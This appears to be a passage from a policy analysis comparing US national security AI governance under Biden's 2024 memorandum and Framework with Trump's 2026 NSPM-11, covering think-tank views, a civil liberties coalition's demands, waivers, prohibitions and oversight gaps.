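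His colleague Emelia Probasco was more optimistic. She cited the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had worked with technology companies on the Maven Smart System and greatly improved the way it directs artillery. She thought the obstacles were slow licensing and how few service members had seen what generative AI could do. Maven is good evidence that the military can adopt commercial software well, but it does not resolve Bresnick's doubts about frontier models.

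Castro did not expect the procurement reforms to succeed just because Biden had ordered them. Hiring and purchasing problems are old and deeply rooted, and he asked why, if agencies could solve them for AI, they had not already done so for cybersecurity or cloud computing. Allen and Goldston agreed that the White House had picked the right problems, and that agencies had struggled with all of them before. One possible answer is that AI had more attention from top officials than those earlier technologies, though that attention was hard to guarantee once Biden left office.

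### Whether safety rules slow adoption

Sullivan argued that safety rules would make the government adopt AI faster, because officials who do not know whether a system is reliable will hesitate to use it. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said. He compared AI to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. Allen and Goldston added that civil servants worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, so a clear list of banned uses and a known route to approval would make it safer for them to try other uses.

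The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, was less sure. *Implications of Biden’s national security memorandum for artificial intelligence* called for adoption to be a priority and warned that adversaries would not respect American limits. It also called for continuing reviews to make sure the rules did not restrict national security uses too much. A longer R Street follow-up was more favourable. It said the memorandum aimed for a balance that avoided overregulation, and described the text as "highly responsive to insights from recent forums and working groups". This is one of the few direct suggestions of outside influence in the commentary. To support it, R Street showed that some provisions agreed with the findings of Senate forums on AI, but it did not name any drafter who had used those findings.

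Both arguments can be right about different rules. A clear ban or a standard test reduces uncertainty, while a long assessment before each use takes up staff time even when everyone understands what it requires. Sullivan's railroad example supports common technical standards better than case-by-case reviews, and the government's rules included both.

### Objections to the competitive approach

Some critics objected to the goal itself. The Future of Life Institute cautioned against "a purely competitive approach" and argued that the United States needed to work with its strategic competitors as well as its allies, because a stable international framework for AI would otherwise be harder to build. Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official, argued in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* that talk of winning "the competition for the 21st century" would not help the United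 States reach agreement with China or anyone else on governing AI.

The administration had not ruled out cooperation. The State Department's strategy on international norms had to include guidance on engaging with competitors, and Sullivan defended the talks that American and Chinese officials had held in Geneva in May 2024. Bill Drexel of CNAS said the talks had not yet produced anything tangible. Castro was more sceptical than either side and doubted that American statements about norms would sway China at all. The critics' case is strongest on risks that neither country can control alone, such as accidents or misuse by third parties, and weaker on theft, because the United States has good reason to protect its models whatever tone it takes with China.

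### Ideas that lasted into 2025 and 2026

Think tanks continued to make proposals on data centres after Biden left office. In its 2025 advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress asked for "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up construction of clusters of at least five gigawatts in return for security commitments. It also asked for measures to attract "superstar" AI talent. Biden had preferred clean power, but the institute now wanted gas turbines to supply much of the near-term demand. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, urged Trump to replace Biden's January 2025 infrastructure order. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still supported reforms at home, but argued that no democracy could build the world's AI infrastructure alone and proposed a coalition.

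Protection against theft returned to the agenda in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, responded with a ten-part plan. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino proposed technical standards for high-security data centres, a small trial of secure computing, and voluntary partnerships between the NSA and frontier developers to detect threats. They also wanted a dedicated intelligence team to track rivals' computing power, models and talent. Rosen had earlier criticised the competitive language of 2024, so she evidently saw no conflict between protecting American models and seeking agreement with China.

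Several of these requests extend directions that Biden had already given in section 3.2, which was still in force when IAPS made them. IAPS evidently considered his orders insufficient. Rosen and Covino estimate that China is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier, less than half the lead that Scharre assumed in 2024. A shorter lead makes Scharre's point about slow adoption more pressing, because the government has less time to use an advantage before it disappears.

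Guarding the weights does not prevent copying by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Another 2026 IAPS memo, *AI Distillation Attacks*, found that the White House and Congress had begun to act on the problem but had left gaps.

Support for a national strategy also came from the right. On 15 May 2026, three weeks before Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026).

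## Limits on the government's own use of AI: the July 2024 letter, the Framework and its replacement

Most of the think tanks that wrote about China wanted the government to adopt more AI, and faster. In July 2024 a coalition made up mainly of civil rights and privacy groups wrote to the White House with concerns about how agencies might use AI in decisions about individuals, such as whom to watch, search at the border, put on a watchlist or target with lethal force.

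### The letter to Sullivan and Reed

The coalition addressed its letter to the two officials in charge of the drafting, Jake Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Twelve organisations signed, among them the Brennan Center for Justice, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Kat Duffy and Tarah Wheeler of the Council on Foreign Relations and Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council also signed as individuals; according to a note below the signatures, their institutions did not endorse the letter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another signatory, announced the letter on 23 July (EPIC (2024)), three days before the 270-day deadline for the draft.

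The coalition wanted OMB memo M-24-10, the rules for civilian agencies, to be the baseline. That memo exempted national security systems, but the boundary between those systems and others is blurred. A monitoring system at a port of entry may serve both ordinary enforcement and national security, and agencies across the government license the same commercial AI products. If the rules for national security were weaker, an agency could avoid a safeguard by labelling a system as exempt. The coalition also argued that many of the programmes AI would expand had vague standards, and that nobody had properly tested whether they worked.

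The signatories also wanted someone outside the agencies to check compliance, and warned against letting the national security state "grade its own homework on AI". They urged the administration to work with Congress to give more authority and money to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, or to create an equivalent.

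### How the Framework worked

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) sorted uses of AI by risk and prohibited nine, some only under certain conditions. For example, agencies could not let AI make final decisions on a person's immigration status, or use it to remove humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The Framework allowed high-impact uses of AI, with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to, for example, national security, civil rights, privacy or safety. The Framework presumed that seven kinds of activity were high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone (physical traits such as faces), classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and work on dangerous biological or chemical materials. Agencies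 had to check every existing and planned use against the definition.

Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to start following twelve minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency first had to assess the system's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, it was not supposed to use the system. It then had to test the AI in realistic conditions and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone who had not helped to develop it. Other practices covered bias, operator training, human oversight and channels for reporting misuse. Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it.

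An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year and then renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officers could not delegate this power. They had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days and review all waivers every year. They could not waive the nine prohibitions.

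AI in autonomous weapons came under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

### The letter and the Framework compared

Some early commentary is a poor guide to what the coalition obtained because it judged only the memorandum's outline of the Framework. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the NSC, and Brianna Rosen both wrote in Just Security as if the Framework were still to come. This table uses the Framework's text.

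| The coalition's demand | What the Framework contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 as the baseline | Similar safeguards; uses listed in M-24-10 count as high-impact if they occur in the United States, affect US persons or concern immigration | Largely met |
| Ban or heavily restrict eight kinds of use, such as mass surveillance, target selection and emotion recognition | Nine bans, most with qualifications; several of the eight, such as social media monitoring, allowed with safeguards | Partly met |
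| Waivers only when strictly necessary, and for a limited time | One-year limit, but renewable; an "unacceptable impediment" to operations is enough | Partly met |
| Public disclosure of which systems the rules cover, how agencies use them and what safeguards apply | Yearly count of waivers; lists of categories that departments add; oversight reports as far as secrecy allows. The inventory of actual uses goes to the national security adviser | Mostly unmet |
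| Regular reports to Congress, the oversight board and the NSC | Reports to agency heads and the national security adviser; no mention of Congress or the board | Mostly unmet |
| Oversight from outside the agencies | None | Unmet |

The row on Congress needs a qualification, because Congress could learn about waivers through civil liberties officers' reports. The officers had to list every waiver, with its justification, in their annual reports under Public Law 110-53, which already requires them to report to congressional committees. Congress had no similar way to learn about high-impact systems that followed all the rules.

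The Framework could not have met the last demand in full, because only Congress can expand the oversight board's jurisdiction. But the drafters could have told agencies to cooperate with the board on the counterterrorism programmes it already reviews.

### A narrow prohibition

Under the first ban on the list, agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights, such as free speech. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU both singled out this ban in Just Security. Patel pointed out that the word "solely" matters because an agency can usually name some other factor as well as speech. Toomey said that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had easily got around similar limits by citing an additional reason, however vague.

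Suppose an agency wants software to identify people who posted in support of a protest. The ban applies if the posts are the only criterion, but if the agency adds a second, such as recent foreign travel, it can argue that the ban no longer applies, even if the posts account for nearly all of the selection. Monitoring Americans' social media would still be a high-impact use, so the agency would have to assess and test the software unless its chief AI officer waived those steps. A separate ban on unlawfully burdening free speech would also still apply, but it covers only what the law already forbids.

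The word "solely" has a purpose, because people who plan violence often discuss it in the same posts as their politics, and a ban on any use of protected speech could stop an agency from following them. But the drafters could have chosen something in between, such as banning selection based "mainly" on protected activity.

Most of the other bans had qualifications too. Agencies could not infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometrics alone, but could if they added other data. They could use AI to detect emotions for "a lawful and justified reason", and to estimate civilian casualties after rigorous testing and under trained supervision. Only the bans on final immigration decisions and nuclear weapons, two of the nine, had no such condition, and officials could still use advice from AI when making immigration decisions.

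### Who would check the agencies

Patel thought the rules for high-impact uses, which she found broadly similar to OMB's, mattered more than the bans. She objected mainly that almost all of the work would happen out of public view. The public would not know which programmes came under the Framework and which under M-24-10, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

She also doubted that internal watchdogs could prevent abuses. Homeland Security has a civil rights office and a privacy office, but she said weak powers and little support from leadership had kept them from stopping abuses, including religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She wanted some of the technical staff that agencies were hiring for AI to work on oversight. The coalition had asked the White House to strengthen these offices. The Framework directed department heads to give oversight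 officials enough information, expertise and funding, but it gave those officials no new power to stop a system.

Deeks argued that secrecy makes outside scrutiny more important. She described a "double black box", in which agencies use hard-to-understand algorithms in operations the public cannot see. Officials are more likely to make a lawful and effective decision if they must justify it to someone "somewhat removed from the fray". She suggested that the NSC lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, similar to the reported process for targeted killings, and set a high bar for exemptions. The Framework left these decisions to each agency, and the national security adviser learned of a waiver only after the chief AI officer had granted it.

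Rosen called the new interagency processes a crucial first step, but thought the lack of an outside oversight board was a serious gap. She wrote that if the intelligence agencies ran the waiver process themselves, they would be grading their own homework, a phrase the coalition had also used. The Framework let them do so, and although it required an "independent" evaluation of each high-impact system, the evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

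Toomey also objected that the memorandum gave people harmed by AI no right to notice or redress, while OMB's rules for civilian agencies gave them some. The Framework did provide both for federal employees, service members and people with job offers. If AI informed a decision to deny one of them a security clearance, the agency had to say so and, where practicable, let a human reconsider the decision. A traveller placed on a watchlist with the help of AI had no such right. The Framework only recommended that agencies consider making their oversight officials responsible for complaint procedures.

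Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, was more positive. He had co-written the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had an exception for national security, so he was glad to see any prohibited uses at all, and glad that emotion detection was among them. Asked whether the memorandum placed meaningful limits on agencies, he answered "kind of, maybe", and he found the Framework more promising. He compared both documents with what the government was required to do, and they went well beyond it. Patel and Toomey, whose organisations had asked for more, judged the documents by what was missing.

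In the Atlantic Council's January 2025 markup, published by DFRLab, experts welcomed the risk-management practices and the requirement for unclassified reports. But they thought some prohibitions were too narrow, and doubted that training would be enough to stop staff from trusting AI too readily or deliberately misusing it. Patel and Toomey were two of the ten contributors, so the markup is not independent confirmation of their point about the bans.

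### The case for flexibility and secrecy

The administration wanted agencies to use more AI, and strict bans could have prevented valuable or unforeseen uses. Breaking Defense (2024) summed up the approach as regulating sensitive uses without slowing the country in its technology race with China. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, which wanted continuing reviews of the rules, argued that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to know all of its advantages and disadvantages yet.

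Waivers can sometimes protect people as well as operations. Testing a system for ethnic bias, for instance, might require an agency to collect sensitive data about Americans that it would otherwise never hold. In a crisis, an agency might also need a new system before it can finish a full assessment. These are good reasons to allow exceptions in particular cases, but they do not justify allowing unlimited renewals.

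The Framework justified secrecy as necessary to protect classified information and intelligence sources and methods. A public list of surveillance tools could help the people under surveillance avoid them. The coalition had anticipated this objection and asked for unclassified summaries and declassification reviews rather than the release of every detail. The need for secrecy is also a much weaker argument against oversight by Congress or the oversight board, since both can review classified programmes.

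### NSPM-11 and the missing rules

Patel had warned in October 2024 that the documents might not survive a new administration. On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not name the Framework, but the phrase presumably covers it, since no document was more closely associated with the memorandum. The deadline for the minimum practices had passed a little over thirteen months earlier.

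Trump organised the new policy under four pillars:

- **Adoption:** give national security staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build systems in-house where those will not do.
- **Assurance:** make sure that systems are reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can interfere with them.
- **Accountability:** hold commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and do not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

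The contract rules enforce the third pillar. Companies must not be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end the work of companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, whether as contractors or subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions under Trump let an agency keep a supplier that it would otherwise have to drop, whereas a waiver under Biden released an agency from a safeguard.

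The rules followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, saw "no other interpretation" of the memo's origin than this dispute, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Contract terms had limited surveillance and targeting independently of the agencies' own rules, and NSPM-11 largely removes that limit.

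Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write new governance rules for AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) treats the committee as a cybersecurity body. No public version of the rules seems to have appeared by early December. The two bodies may have issued them privately, since NSPM-11 does not order them to publish.

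NSPM-11 does call for the rules to be as consistent as is appropriate with those for civilian agencies, such as OMB memo M-25-21. The coalition had also wanted the national security rules to follow the civilian ones, but under Trump, OMB had since replaced the earlier civilian memo, M-24-10, with M-25-21.

According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. With six weeks left, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a limited update of the directive's definitions.

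### Burden, loss or continuity

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The Framework did tell chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion, which may be what the White House meant. Its twelve practices for each high-impact system also meant real paperwork. But the fact sheet gives no example of a project that the rules delayed or stopped. The charge about suppliers is harder to accept, because Biden's memorandum had told agencies to promote competition among contractors.

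The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had replaced a detailed set of protections with only general principles. It also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The Framework had covered people going through immigration as well as "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes permanent residents.

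Writing for CFR, Michael Horowitz saw "more continuity than change". He argued that both presidents made human commanders responsible for the use of AI, as experts from both parties had long recommended. He also said that an update of Directive 3000.09 was already expected. He was less sure that this White House would carry out its own policy, because accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

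Horowitz is right about the principles, and in one respect the two texts are closer than EPIC suggests. Trump's ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law, but the same was true of Biden's bans on "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people because of their race or religion. EPIC is right about the specific limits, because NSPM-11 contains no ban on AI making final immigration decisions, no list of high-impact uses and no yearly count of waivers. New governance rules could restore some of these, but if the rules are secret, the public will not know whether they have.

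Horowitz and his co-author Vinh Nguyen both wanted Congress to be more involved. Nguyen asked it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the new accountability rules into law, arguing that the executive should not set the limits alone. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reported.
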